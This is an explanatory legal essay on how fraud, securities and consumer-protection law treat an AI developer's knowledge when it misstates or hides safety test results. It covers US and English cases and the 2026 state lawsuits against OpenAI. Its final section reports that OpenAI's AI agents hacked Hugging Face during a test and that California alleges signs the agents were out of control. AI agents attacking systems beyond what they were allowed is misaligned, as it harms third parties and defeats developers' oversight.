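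The justices unanimously reversed. The act defines "knowingly" to include actual knowledge, deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard, and the Court found that all three depend on what the defendant thought when it submitted the claim. It gave the example of a driver who sees a vague sign, "Drive Only Reasonable Speeds". The driver may still know what the sign means if a police officer has already told him that anything over 50 miles an hour is unreasonable. The Court distinguished *Safeco* as a case about a different statute and the word "willfully". It did not decide what the pharmacies had actually believed.

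*SuperValu* looks like the better guide to fraud by AI developers, because the Court based its reading on the common law of fraud, while *Safeco* concerned a company's mistake about its legal duties. If a developer bills a federal agency for a model after certifying that tests found "no meaningful risk", its lawyers could later argue that a 3 percent risk is not meaningful. Many people might agree, but the argument would not protect an executive who thought the certificate was false when he signed it. The same focus on actual belief helps a sincere executive whose definition of "meaningful" was unusual, unless he realised there was a substantial risk that the agency meant something else.

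### Recklessness in securities cases

*Hochfelder* left open whether recklessness is enough under Rule 10b-5, and the Supreme Court has never decided. Every federal appeal court to consider the question has held that it is, but they define recklessness narrowly. Many use a formula that the Seventh Circuit adopted in *Sundstrand v. Sun Chemical* (1977), which requires an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger of misleading investors. The defendant must have known about the danger, or it must have been "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it".

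Courts disagree about whether the last part of the formula means that an obvious danger is enough even if the defendant missed it, or only that obviousness is good evidence that the defendant noticed. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, took the second view in *Gebhart v. SEC* (2010) and looks at the defendant's actual state of mind. An honest executive who overlooked an obvious danger can therefore escape liability there if the court believes him.

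The Second Circuit, which covers New York, describes recklessness in terms that are easier for investors to use. In *Novak v. Kasaks* (2000), shareholders alleged that the clothing chain AnnTaylor kept old, unsaleable stock on its books at full value. The court said investors can show recklessness if executives knew facts or had access to information suggesting their statements were inaccurate, or failed to check information they had a duty to monitor. An executive who vouches for a model's safety without opening the test results in her inbox probably faces more legal risk under this approach than under the Ninth Circuit's. Under either approach, investors must have specific evidence of scienter when they file suit.

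### When an opinion misleads

"We believe the model is safe" is a statement of opinion, which a company can make honestly and still be wrong. *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) explains when investors can sue over such a statement. Omnicare, which supplied medicines to nursing homes, said in the registration statement for a share offering that it believed its contracts with drug makers were lawful. The government later sued it over alleged kickbacks. The Supreme Court held that an honest opinion is not an "untrue statement" merely because it turns out to be wrong, but it identified three ways in which an opinion can mislead.

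The simplest way for a statement of opinion to be false is that the speaker does not hold the opinion. Anyone who says "we believe" asserts a fact about their own mind, so a chief executive who says "we believe the model is safe" while privately thinking it is dangerous has misstated that fact.

A statement of opinion can also contain a false claim of fact. The Court's example was a manufacturer who says he believes his televisions have the highest resolution available because they use a patented technology that his competitors lack. If there is no such technology, the statement is false even if he sincerely believes the resolution is the highest. Similarly, "we believe the model is safe because outside biologists tested it" is false if none did.

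Last, an opinion can mislead by omission. Investors assume that a company has some basis for its opinions, so it misleads them if it leaves out facts about its inquiries or knowledge that conflict with what they would reasonably assume. A company that says it believes its conduct is lawful misleads investors if it leaves out that it never consulted a lawyer or that it knows the government disagrees. Similarly, a company could mislead them by saying "We believe the model is safe" without disclosing that it had tested only an earlier version.

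However, companies do not have to disclose every doubt. The Court imagined six senior lawyers approving a practice while one junior lawyer objected, and said that omitting the objection would not make the company's opinion misleading, even if the junior lawyer turned out to be right. Investors' expectations also depend on context, and they would assume more care behind a formal filing than behind an offhand remark.

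*Omnicare* concerned a registration statement, for which investors don't have to prove scienter. Appeals courts have since used its analysis in Rule 10b-5 cases, but only to decide whether an opinion was misleading. Investors in those cases must also prove that the speaker misled people knowingly or recklessly.

### Silence and predictions

Under *Macquarie*, a listed developer that says nothing about a dangerous test result may escape liability under Rule 10b-5. The Court relied on the wording of paragraph (b), which prohibits leaving out facts "necessary in order to make the statements made... not misleading". An omission therefore breaches paragraph (b) only if it makes a statement misleading. The Court did not decide whether silence could breach paragraphs (a) and (c), which deal with fraudulent schemes.

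In 1995, Congress created a safe harbour for forward-looking statements, such as a sales forecast or a plan for a product. An investor who sues over such a statement must prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading; recklessness is not enough. If the statement came from a company, an executive officer with that knowledge must have made or approved it. The company also has a defence if it labelled the statement as forward-looking and added meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Most appeal courts treat the two defences as alternatives, so a meaningful warning may protect even a prediction that the speaker did not believe.

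The safe harbour covers only private lawsuits, and only companies that already file regular reports with the SEC. It also excludes statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised on the day its shares began trading that the company would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" for as long as safety required, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise concerns future conduct, and nothing suggests that it was insincere. If anyone sued over it, a court would first have to decide whether a statement made on listing day was connected with the IPO. The same promise made a year later would be much more likely to qualify for protection.

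The statement "no meaningful risk" describes what a test found, so the safe harbour would not cover it at any time.

### Registration statements

Section 11 of the Securities Act comes close to strict liability. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood or leaves out a material fact that it had to include, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving what anyone knew. In *Herman & MacLean v. Huddleston* (1983), the Supreme Court described the company's liability as "virtually absolute, even for innocent misstatements". Directors and underwriters can defend themselves by showing that they investigated reasonably and believed the statement was true, but the company cannot.

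The company can still reduce what it pays. An investor who bought 1,000 shares at an offering price of $50 and still holds them at the time of the lawsuit, when they are worth $30, can claim $20,000, minus any part of the fall that the company proves had another cause. The company also owes nothing to a buyer who knew the truth.

Several leading AI developers are now subject to this rule or may soon be. Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Google's parent, Alphabet, have been public for years. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, went public in June 2026. Anthropic followed on 19 November, raising $81.3 billion at $83 a share (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). OpenAI announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft registration statement (CBS News, *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*). *Sam Altman says OpenAI's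 IPO window has been pushed to 2027* (Garfinkle, 2026) reports that the company will not list this year. A draft creates no liability under section 11, which applies once a registration statement takes effect.

These filings discuss AI safety at length. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* reports that Anthropic's contained about 94 pages of risk factors, including a warning that its models "may behave in unintended, misaligned, or autonomous ways". A warning that something "may" happen can mislead if it has already happened. In 2021 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Alphabet on this theory because its quarterly reports said its risk factors had not materially changed, although the company had discovered a bug that exposed users' data. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports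 that Anthropic's filing also cited its recent cybersecurity incidents. That disclosure makes this kind of claim harder to bring over those incidents.

The SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, wants to shorten companies' lists of risk factors. In February 2026 he suggested protecting companies that leave out the effects of publicised events likely to affect most companies, according to Mondaq's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform*. That would do little for a developer that hid its own test results, which are neither public nor common to most companies. A&O Shearman's *The SEC's Public Company Agenda* (2026) notes that by late November the SEC had not proposed any meaningful litigation reform.

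Section 11 does not require investors to prove scienter, but they may still have trouble using it. Under *Slack Technologies v. Pirani* (2023), they must show that their own shares were issued under the misleading registration statement. This is easy for someone who bought directly in the offering but harder for someone who bought on the exchange, where shares from the offering may mix with others. Anthropic let employees other than its founders sell up to 10 percent of their holdings from the first day, so the mixing could have begun immediately.

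SpaceX has gone further and restricted how its shareholders can sue. Its bylaws send section 11 claims to a Texas state court and Rule 10b-5 claims to arbitration, and require shareholders to bring both individually, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *SpaceX's Novel Shareholder Dispute-Resolution Bylaws Could Have Far-Reaching Implications*. It is uncertain whether the ban on class actions in court is enforceable. If it is, few shareholders who lost $500 will sue, even if they have little to prove.

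### Customers and punitive damages

Customers usually rely on the common law instead. Most American courts accept either knowledge or recklessness as the state of mind for a false statement. The Restatement (Second) of Torts, an influential summary of the common law, also treats a statement as fraudulent if the speaker is less confident in it than he states or implies. A sales manager who says a model "cannot" reveal patient records, but privately thinks only that it probably won't, could be liable under this test.

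Fraudulent concealment is harder to prove. A customer in California must show that the defendant had a duty to disclose a fact, that it intentionally hid the fact and meant to deceive, that the customer did not know the fact, and that the concealment caused harm. Carelessness is not enough, because a defendant cannot intentionally hide a fact it has overlooked.

A customer who wins may also ask for punitive damages, which punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim. Except in claims for breach of contract, section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows them for oppression, fraud or malice. It defines fraud as intentional misrepresentation, deceit or concealment of a material fact known to the defendant, intended to deprive someone of property or legal rights or otherwise cause injury. Recklessness about the truth, which may be enough for ordinary damages, does not meet this definition.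 A customer who cannot prove this kind of fraud might still prove malice, which includes despicable conduct in wilful and conscious disregard of other people's safety.

The statute also limits which employees can expose a company to punitive damages. An officer, director or managing agent must have committed, authorised or later approved the wrong, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety or rights. In *White v. Ultramar* (1999), the California Supreme Court defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine corporate policy. A manager responsible for eight convenience stores and at least 65 employees qualified. The head of a developer's safety team, who decides how much risk is acceptable before a release, would probably qualify too, but an engineer who deletes embarrassing logs on his own initiative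 probably would not.

### The invented case under fraud law

Suppose the developer in the invented case is a listed company, its share price falls when the six dangerous answers become public, and investors sue under Rule 10b-5 over the phrase "no meaningful risk".

An early draft of the report might be the investors' best evidence of intent. If it described the six answers and the author later deleted the passage, the author clearly knew about them. But the author may have deleted it either to protect the share price or out of worry that the details would help someone repeat the attack, so a margin comment giving the reason could decide the case.

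Wilful blindness matters if the author never saw the results. If a tester told him that some of the weapons trials had gone badly, and he replied that he would rather not see the logs until the report was out, his reply would be a deliberate step to avoid the truth. The investors would still have to prove that he thought the results probably contradicted his report. If he considered the tester an alarmist, he would not be wilfully blind, though he might be reckless.

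An author who knew about the three-to-two vote has a fair defence to a charge of recklessness, because the majority's support makes it hard to call publishing the phrase an extreme departure from ordinary care. An author who knew that a review had taken place but never asked about the result is in a weaker position, at least in New York, because checking the result was part of the job.

"No meaningful risk" is probably an opinion, even without the words "we believe", because it expresses a judgement. If the author sincerely held it, the investors would have to base their claim on what the report left out. The company would compare the two dissenters to the junior lawyer in *Omnicare*. The comparison is not very good, since two out of five equally qualified reviewers is a much larger share than one junior against six seniors. The investors could reasonably say that they took the phrase to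 reflect something closer to agreement.

If the same phrase had appeared in the registration statement for the developer's IPO, buyers could recover from the company without proving any of these states of mind. They would still have to show that the phrase was untrue or misleading, and because it is an opinion, whether it was untrue would depend partly on whether its author believed it. Their strongest argument would then be the omission of the two dissenting votes, which would not require proof that anyone meant to hide the votes.

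## Dishonesty and dishonest concealment in English law

American courts disagree about whether a speaker can be reckless about a danger he never noticed. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, settled in *Derry v Peek* (1889) that he cannot be in an English claim for deceit, the civil wrong of fraud. Hiding a fact, as opposed to misstating it, usually leads to liability in English law only if the concealment was also dishonest, which is decided by a separate test.

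### Honest but careless statements

The Plymouth, Devonport and District Tramways Company had permission from Parliament to run its trams with horses, or with steam if the Board of Trade consented. In 1883 its directors issued a prospectus stating that the company had the right to use steam, without mentioning that it needed the Board's consent. Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board then refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and Peek sued the five directors.

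The directors testified that they had considered the consent a formality. One of them, a barrister called Wilde, had assumed that if the Board had any objection, it would have raised it when it first saw the plans. The Court of Appeal held the directors liable because they had no reasonable grounds for believing their statement. The House of Lords reversed that decision. Lord Herschell explained that a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker knows it is false, does not believe it, or makes it recklessly, without caring whether it is true. He regarded the third as an example of the second, since someone who does not care whether a statement is true has no real belief in it. The directors believed their statement, so they had not committed fraud.

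The unreasonableness of a claimed belief can still be evidence that the speaker did not hold it. Lord Herschell thought a belief could be so baseless that a court would not accept that anyone had held it. He also said that a speaker who "purposely abstained from inquiring" into the facts has no honest belief. The U.S. Supreme Court reached a similar result in *Global-Tech* by treating wilful blindness as a form of knowledge.

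A good motive is no defence for a speaker who knows the statement is false. The claimant must prove that the speaker meant him to act on the statement, but need not also prove an "intention to deceive", according to Maitland Chambers' summary of *ECO3 Capital v Ludsin Overseas* (2013).

The English tort of deceit also requires more than *Omnicare* does before a speaker is liable for what an opinion implies. In *FoodCo v Henry Boot Developments* (2010), tenants at a motorway service area sued its developer over a prediction. They had to show both that a reader would take the prediction to rest on reasonable grounds and that the developer had understood it that way. "We believe the model is safe" may suggest to customers that someone has tested the current version, but the speaker is liable in deceit for that suggestion only if he realised he was making it.

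Lord Herschell reached his conclusion with some reluctance. He saw a good case for making people who issue a prospectus liable for carelessness, but thought that Parliament would have to do it, which it did the following year. Since the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a customer who signs a contract because of the other party's false statement can claim damages unless that party proves it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A careless AI developer may therefore not be liable for deceit but still have to compensate its customers.

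### The test for dishonesty

The modern test for dishonesty comes from *Ivey v Genting Casinos* (2017), a UK Supreme Court case about a card game. Phil Ivey, a professional gambler, won about £7.7 million from a London casino by spotting tiny differences in the patterns on the backs of the cards, and the casino refused to pay. The trial judge accepted that Ivey sincerely thought his method was legitimate, but held that it was cheating. The Supreme Court agreed.

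The Court also restated the two-stage test for dishonesty in this case. The first stage is to establish what the person actually knew or believed. A belief must be genuine but does not have to be reasonable. The judge or jury then decide whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people, whether or not the person realised that such people would think so.

That last point was new in criminal law. Since *Ghosh*, a 1982 case about a surgeon who claimed fees he was not owed, prosecutors had also had to prove that the defendant knew other people would consider his conduct dishonest. Lord Hughes objected that under this rule, the more warped a defendant's standards were, the better his chance of acquittal. He mentioned a man who had kept an overpayment from a bookmaker because he considered bookmakers fair game. Under *Ghosh*, a jury had to acquit such a man if he was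 telling the truth about his views.

The first stage still protects people who have misunderstood the facts. A visitor from a country with free buses who gets off without paying is not dishonest, because he believes that nobody has to pay.

Lord Hughes's remarks were not strictly binding, because the Court had decided that cheating does not require dishonesty. In *R v Barton and Booth* (2020), David Barton, who had obtained more than £4 million from wealthy, isolated residents of the luxury nursing home he ran, argued that *Ghosh* still applied. The Court of Appeal held that *Ivey* now governs every criminal case, and added that the first stage of the test covers all the circumstances the defendant knew about and his reasons for acting.

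An AI developer's reasons for withholding information could matter a great deal. Suppose a manager removes some test results from a public report because she fears that the details would help someone build a weapon. A jury would take her fear into account and might well consider her honest. If she removed them because they would put off customers, a jury would be much more likely to find her dishonest.

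### The Fraud Act

Under the *Fraud Act 2006*, a person can commit fraud by lying or by staying silent, and the maximum sentence is ten years. Both forms require dishonesty and an intention to make a gain, for oneself or someone else, or to cause a loss or a risk of loss.

Section 2 of the Fraud Act 2006 covers lying. The statement must actually be untrue or misleading, and the speaker must know this or at least know that it might be. An executive who calls a model safe while aware that this might be wrong meets the knowledge requirement, although a jury could still find him honest if he was doing his best with uncertain evidence.

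Section 3 applies to a person who dishonestly fails to disclose information that he has a legal duty to disclose. The Home Office's explanatory notes to the Act (2006) list possible sources of such a duty, including statutes, contracts, trade customs and relationships of trust, and give the example of a man who deliberately leaves his heart condition out of a life insurance application. The law requires insurance applicants to be unusually candid. Someone selling a used car has no general duty to list its faults, so he does not breach section 3 by keeping quiet about them, even if his silence is morally wrong.

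A legal duty to disclose is likely to be the hardest part of a section 3 case to prove against an AI developer. A contract that obliges the developer to tell a hospital about dangerous test results would create one. A promise of openness in the developer's own safety policy probably would not, unless the policy formed part of a contract. Without a duty, the developer commits no offence under section 3, even if it hid the results dishonestly.

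The intended gain or loss must be in money or other property, but it does not have to occur. "Gain" includes keeping what one already has. A sales director who hides a test result to avoid losing a contract therefore has the necessary intention, but a researcher who hides it only because it embarrasses him may not. Other rules, on attribution and on failing to prevent fraud, determine when the company itself is guilty.

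### Concealment from investors

Investors in companies whose shares trade on a UK market have a separate claim under Schedule 10A to the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000. It covers information, such as an annual report, that a company publishes through official market channels, and protects people who bought, sold or kept shares in reliance on that information.

The required state of mind depends on whether the company made a misleading statement, omitted information or published it late. A company is liable for an untrue or misleading statement if a "person discharging managerial responsibilities" knew that it was untrue or misleading, or was reckless about it. Recklessness is not enough for an omission. Such a person must have known that leaving out information the company was required to include was "a dishonest concealment of a material fact". If the company published information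 late, the investor must prove that one of these people acted dishonestly in delaying it. In practice these people are the company's directors, as the High Court confirmed in a 2022 case about the security company G4S, described in Enyo Law's *Don't be caught out*.

Schedule 10A has its own definition of dishonesty, which is harder to satisfy than the test in *Ivey*. Conduct is dishonest only if people who regularly trade on the market in question, rather than ordinary decent people, regard it as dishonest, and the director was aware of this or "must be taken to have been aware". The definition dates from 2010, and its second part resembles the rule in *Ghosh* that the Supreme Court later rejected. However, the words "must be taken" make it harder for a director to plead ignorance of what everyone else in the market knew.

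Unlike American securities law under *Macquarie*, Schedule 10A does not require an omission to make some statement misleading. An investor can therefore recover for a pure omission, but must prove a more culpable state of mind than American law requires.

The first case to reach trial under these rules concerned Autonomy, a British software company that Hewlett-Packard bought in 2011. Hewlett-Packard alleged that Autonomy's chief executive, Mike Lynch, and its finance chief, Sushovan Hussain, had deceived it about the business. Among other things, Autonomy had resold computer hardware at a loss to keep its revenue up while presenting itself as a pure software company. One Essex Court's *Hewlett-Packard succeeds in landmark Autonomy case* reports that Mr Justice Hildyard held in 2022 that the claimants had "substantially succeeded".

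Only the company is liable to investors under Schedule 10A, and Hewlett-Packard now owned the company, Autonomy. To avoid this problem, according to the law firm CMS, Autonomy admitted that it was liable to its new owner, then sued the two directors for the loss they had caused it.

Despite that result, the judge interpreted the mental element strictly. According to Freshfields' *UK shareholder claims* (2022), a director knows that a statement is untrue only if the facts that make it untrue were present in his mind when the company published it. For an omission, he must have thought about the omission at the time and understood that the company was concealing a material fact. A director who read about a dangerous test result in March but had forgotten it when he approved the annual report in September would not be liable, if the court believed him.

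The investor must prove knowledge or recklessness separately for each misstatement. If an annual report contains ten misstatements and a director knew about only one, the company is liable only for that one. Autonomy's directors could not rely on its auditors having approved, or at least not objected to, its descriptions of the business, because describing the business was the directors' own job. An AI developer's board might likewise be unable to rely on an outside evaluator having read its safety report without objecting.

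The case has been slow and expensive, with a trial that lasted ten months. In 2025 the judge put the losses at roughly £700 million, a fraction of the Schedule 10A claim alone, which Travers Smith, the claimants' solicitors, put at about $4.5 billion. Lynch died in 2024, a few months after a jury in San Francisco acquitted him of criminal fraud over the same sale. A further High Court judgment in March 2026 therefore names the administrator of his estate as the defendant.

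Deceiving investors can also be a crime under section 89 of the Financial Services Act 2012. The section covers knowingly or recklessly making a materially false or misleading statement, and dishonestly concealing material facts. The person must either intend to induce someone to make or avoid an investment, or to exercise or not exercise rights attached to one, or be reckless about whether the statement or concealment will do so. Unlike section 3 of the Fraud Act, section 89 does not mention a legal duty to disclose. The maximum sentence is ten years. The financial regulator can also rely on section 89 in civil proceedings, as it did in *The Financial Conduct Authority v Avacade Ltd*, where the trial judge declared that two companies had contravened the section.

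### The safety tests behind Grenfell Tower

On 14 June 2017 a fire spread up the outside of Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in west London, and killed 72 people. The public inquiry's final report, published in September 2024, found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the cladding panels and insulation. The findings are a useful comparison for AI developers because much of the dishonesty concerned safety tests.

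Arconic made the cladding panels, which had a flammable plastic core. The inquiry found that Arconic had known since the mid-2000s that the panels performed much worse in fire tests when folded into a box shape (a cassette) than when riveted flat. It also found that Arconic deliberately concealed the extent of this danger and did not give the poor results to the body that certified the product. Arconic has denied misleading anyone.

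Celotex made most of the insulation. In 2014, a system containing its product failed a large-scale fire test, so the company had another built with fire-resistant boards added in critical places. The second system passed, and Celotex marketed the insulation without disclosing the boards. The inquiry called this a dishonest scheme to mislead customers. It also found that Kingspan, which made a small part of the insulation, had for years relied on a single successful test from 2005 to claim that its product was suitable for tall buildings in general, knowing this was false.

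Under *Derry v Peek*, it would not matter if the people who arranged the second Celotex test sincerely believed the insulation was safe. Customers relied on an account of how a particular system had performed, and anyone who knew about the extra boards knew that the account was misleading. Prosecutors would still have to prove what particular people knew and, for fraud, that they acted dishonestly and for a financial purpose.

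An inquiry has no power to decide whether anyone is civilly or criminally liable. Prosecutors had not charged any of the manufacturers when this inquiry reported, more than seven years after the fire. The police were investigating possible offences including fraud and corporate manslaughter, and did not expect charging decisions before the end of 2026.

### The invented case in England

A sincere but mistaken belief that the model is safe would defeat a claim for deceit if the author's statement was about safety, as "no meaningful risk" is. If he looked at the six dangerous answers and honestly considered them trivial, he believed what he wrote, and weak reasons for that belief would not make his mistake fraud. The court would consider those reasons when deciding whether he really held that belief, and the agreement of three reviewers would support his case.

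The same belief would be no defence if he had written that no trial produced dangerous help. Even if he was certain the model was safe and wanted only to avoid a pointless scare, he knew about the six answers, so he knew the sentence was false.

The omission of the two dissenting votes is harder to judge. If the author suspected that readers would assume the reviewers were unanimous, he knew that his phrase might be misleading. That would satisfy the knowledge requirement in section 2 of the Fraud Act, even if he agreed with the majority about the model. A jury would still have to find him dishonest, and it might not if he left out the vote count because he thought a short summary had no room for it. If he had written in an email that customers must not find out about the split, an acquittal would be much less likely.

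If the developer's shares traded in London and the phrase appeared in its annual report, investors would also have trouble proving their claim. In the Autonomy case, the judge held that a statement is not false or misleading if it falls within a range of legitimate views, and that real ambiguity counts against the claimant unless the defendant contrived it. Three of five qualified reviewers shared the company's view, and "meaningful" is ambiguous. The investors would have a stronger case if drafts showed that someone had chosen the word because it was vague.

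They could also complain that the report left out the two votes. They would have to show that the company was required to include them, and that a director had thought about the omission and recognised it as dishonest. If the board never learned of the votes, this claim would fail, even if the head of testing had deliberately hidden them.

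## Consumer-protection claims that may need no guilty mind

A state attorney general who thinks an AI developer has hidden a danger can often sue without proving what the company believed, which a fraud case would require. Most state statutes against deceptive business practices define deception by its likely effect on customers. At least eleven states have sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, under such statutes since June 2026.

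Consumer-protection statutes are already in force, which appeals to officials who don't expect Congress to act soon. "We are not going to hold our breath," said the Kansas attorney general, Kris Kobach, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. These statutes also cover harms outside the frontier laws, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, had that kind of harm in mind when he said that "all consumer protection laws apply" to AI, according to The San Francisco Standard's *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety* (2025). *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (Bracewell and Syed, 2026) describes how the Texas attorney general, Ken Paxton, has used his state's statute against technology companies well beyond its traditional uses.

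Penalties can be large because courts count violations separately. California sued Johnson & Johnson over pelvic mesh implants whose instructions and marketing left out serious complications. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), the state Court of Appeal upheld penalties of about $302 million, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. The state did not have to show that any particular patient or surgeon had relied on the material.

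### Misleading statements

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, on which many state laws are modelled, prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement or omission as deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decisions. A company can be liable even if it misled customers innocently. In *FTC v. Algoma Lumber* (1934), sawmills had sold a western yellow pine as "California white pine". Justice Benjamin Cardozo wrote for the Supreme Court that there is a kind of fraud in "clinging to a benefit which is the product of misrepresentation, however innocently made".

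If the developer in the invented case had advertised its model to customers as posing "no meaningful risk", the FTC would have to show that reasonable customers would take the phrase to mean something untrue and that the inaccuracy would matter to them. It would not need to show who chose the phrase or whether that person knew about the two dissenting votes.

To recover money, the FTC usually has to prove more than the violation itself. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the agency's power to seek injunctions in court does not let it obtain refunds for customers. Unless the company broke a specific FTC rule, the agency must first win an administrative order, then persuade a court that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. State attorneys general, however, can generally ask for penalties in their first lawsuit.

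California's Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful, unfair and "fraudulent" business practices. To prove a practice fraudulent, the state has to show only that members of the public are likely to be deceived. In *In re Tobacco II Cases* (2009), the California Supreme Court contrasted this with ordinary fraud, which requires a statement that the speaker knew was false and that a victim relied on. California's False Advertising Law is slightly more demanding, because it requires that the advertiser knew, or with reasonable care should have known, that the statement was untrue or misleading.

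The two California laws would give different results for a developer that tests a tutoring chatbot thoroughly and advertises that it never discusses drugs with children. If a teenager then gets the chatbot to discuss drugs by a method no careful tester would have foreseen, the developer has not broken the False Advertising Law, but a court could still order it to withdraw the advertisement under the Unfair Competition Law.

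Many of the practices prohibited by the Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act require no particular state of mind. In *Pennington v. Singleton* (1980), a man sold a used boat that he had described as in excellent condition, unaware that its gear housing had been cracked and badly repaired. The Texas Supreme Court held that he had still violated the act.

The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI takes Florida's test for deception from a 2003 Florida Supreme Court case. The test closely resembles the FTC's and covers any representation, omission or practice "likely to mislead the consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances", to the consumer's detriment. The company's state of mind matters only when the state seeks a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, which requires the violation to be "willful". The statute defines "willful" to include cases where the company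 should have known that its conduct was unfair or deceptive, so negligence can be enough.

### Undisclosed facts

A guilty mind matters more when the company said nothing. Under the Texas act, a company violates the clause on failing to disclose information only if it knew the information at the time of the sale and withheld it to induce a purchase the customer would not otherwise have made. A developer that never discovered a danger therefore cannot have violated that clause.

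California courts have reached a similar position, though the statute has no such wording. In *Wilson v. Hewlett-Packard* (2012), laptop owners complained that Hewlett-Packard had not disclosed a defect in the power connection. The Ninth Circuit dismissed their claims, including one under the Unfair Competition Law, because they had not plausibly alleged that the company knew of the defect when it sold the laptops. A company has no duty to disclose a defect it is unaware of. An attorney general who cannot prove knowledge therefore has good reason to base the case on something the company said.

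| Law | State of mind for a misleading statement | State of mind for a failure to disclose | Effect on remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act, section 5 | None | None | Refunds usually require conduct that a reasonable person would have known was dishonest or fraudulent |
| California Unfair Competition Law | None | Knowledge, at least for product defects | Wilfulness can increase the penalty |
| California False Advertising Law | Knew or should have known | The same, if the omission makes a statement misleading | Wilfulness can increase the penalty |
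| Texas Deceptive Trade Practices Act | None for many listed practices | Knowledge and intent to induce a purchase | Knowing that the conduct was illegal can increase the penalty |
| Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act | None | None stated | Penalties require that the company knew or should have known |

### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued five OpenAI entities and chief executive Sam Altman on 1 June 2026. The state alleges that OpenAI told the public "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" and described safety as core to its mission, while concealing that the chatbot could encourage self-harm and violence or foster addiction.

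Much of the complaint is about what OpenAI knew. Florida alleges that the company cut safety testing for GPT-4o from months to one week to launch a day before Google released a rival, and that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time. The complaint also cites OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which acknowledged that the model might give advice on committing crimes.

Florida's deception claim does not depend on these allegations, but its fraud claim does. In the fraud claim, Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. "Should have known" describes negligence. The Florida Supreme Court listed knowledge that the statement was false as an element of fraud in *Butler v. Yusem* (2010), so Florida will probably have to prove that OpenAI knew ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers.

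Knowledge could also increase punitive damages. Florida law normally limits them to $500,000 or three times the compensation, whichever is greater. The limit rises to $2 million or four times the compensation if the defendant acted solely for unreasonable financial gain and a policy-making officer actually knew how dangerous the conduct was. That may be one reason so much of the complaint is about Altman and his commercial motives.

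Florida wants the court to award damages and civil penalties and to order OpenAI to stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks or failing to warn of them. The state's other claims include public nuisance and strict liability for a defective product. *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* (Field, 2026) reports that OpenAI has argued in private lawsuits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University that ChatGPT is not a product. That argument could defeat the strict liability claims but not the deception claim, because Florida's consumer statute also covers services.

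The case has hardly reached these questions. OpenAI moved it to federal court because the complaint refers to a federal law on children's privacy. Florida replied that it was relying only on state law, according to WQCS's *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon* (2026). The judge returned the case to state court in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

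On 28 September Florida asked the state court for a temporary order to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from developing new models without independent safeguards and approval. OpenAI replied that it had already paused training its most capable models and would resume only when confident that it had additional safeguards (WLRN, *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026)). The judge had not ruled on the request by the end of the month.

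### The October lawsuits

Eight states sued OpenAI together on 14 October, each in its own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Texas was not among them. The states, whose attorneys general come from both major parties, allege that OpenAI misled people about ChatGPT's safety and created a public nuisance, and they want civil penalties, damages and changes to how the chatbot works (Geo News, *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026)). *Eight States Sue OpenAI Over ChatGPT Safety Risks* (Field, 2026) reports that the states accuse OpenAI of knowingly misleading the public. OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that no system is perfect and pointed to protections such as parental controls (Mint, *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026)).

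Texas filed its own suit that month against OpenAI Global LLC and Altman under the Deceptive Trade Practices Act. Fox 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors* reports that the state accuses OpenAI of marketing ChatGPT as safe and reliable while releasing an undertrained product without adequate guardrails. Texas wants penalties and an injunction. OpenAI said it works with experts to reduce risks and would like state rules that apply to the whole industry. Texas may not have to prove the knowledge and intent required by the Act's failure-to-disclose clause, because it bases its case on what OpenAI told customers.

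The allegations in all nine cases remain unproven.

### Why California alleges knowledge

California's suit, filed on 16 November, is about how OpenAI tests its models. In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. The state says OpenAI assured the public it ran such tests under strict controls and constant oversight, while ignoring or missing signs that its agents were out of control (The Vanguard USA, *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026)). It also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation, which the company denies.

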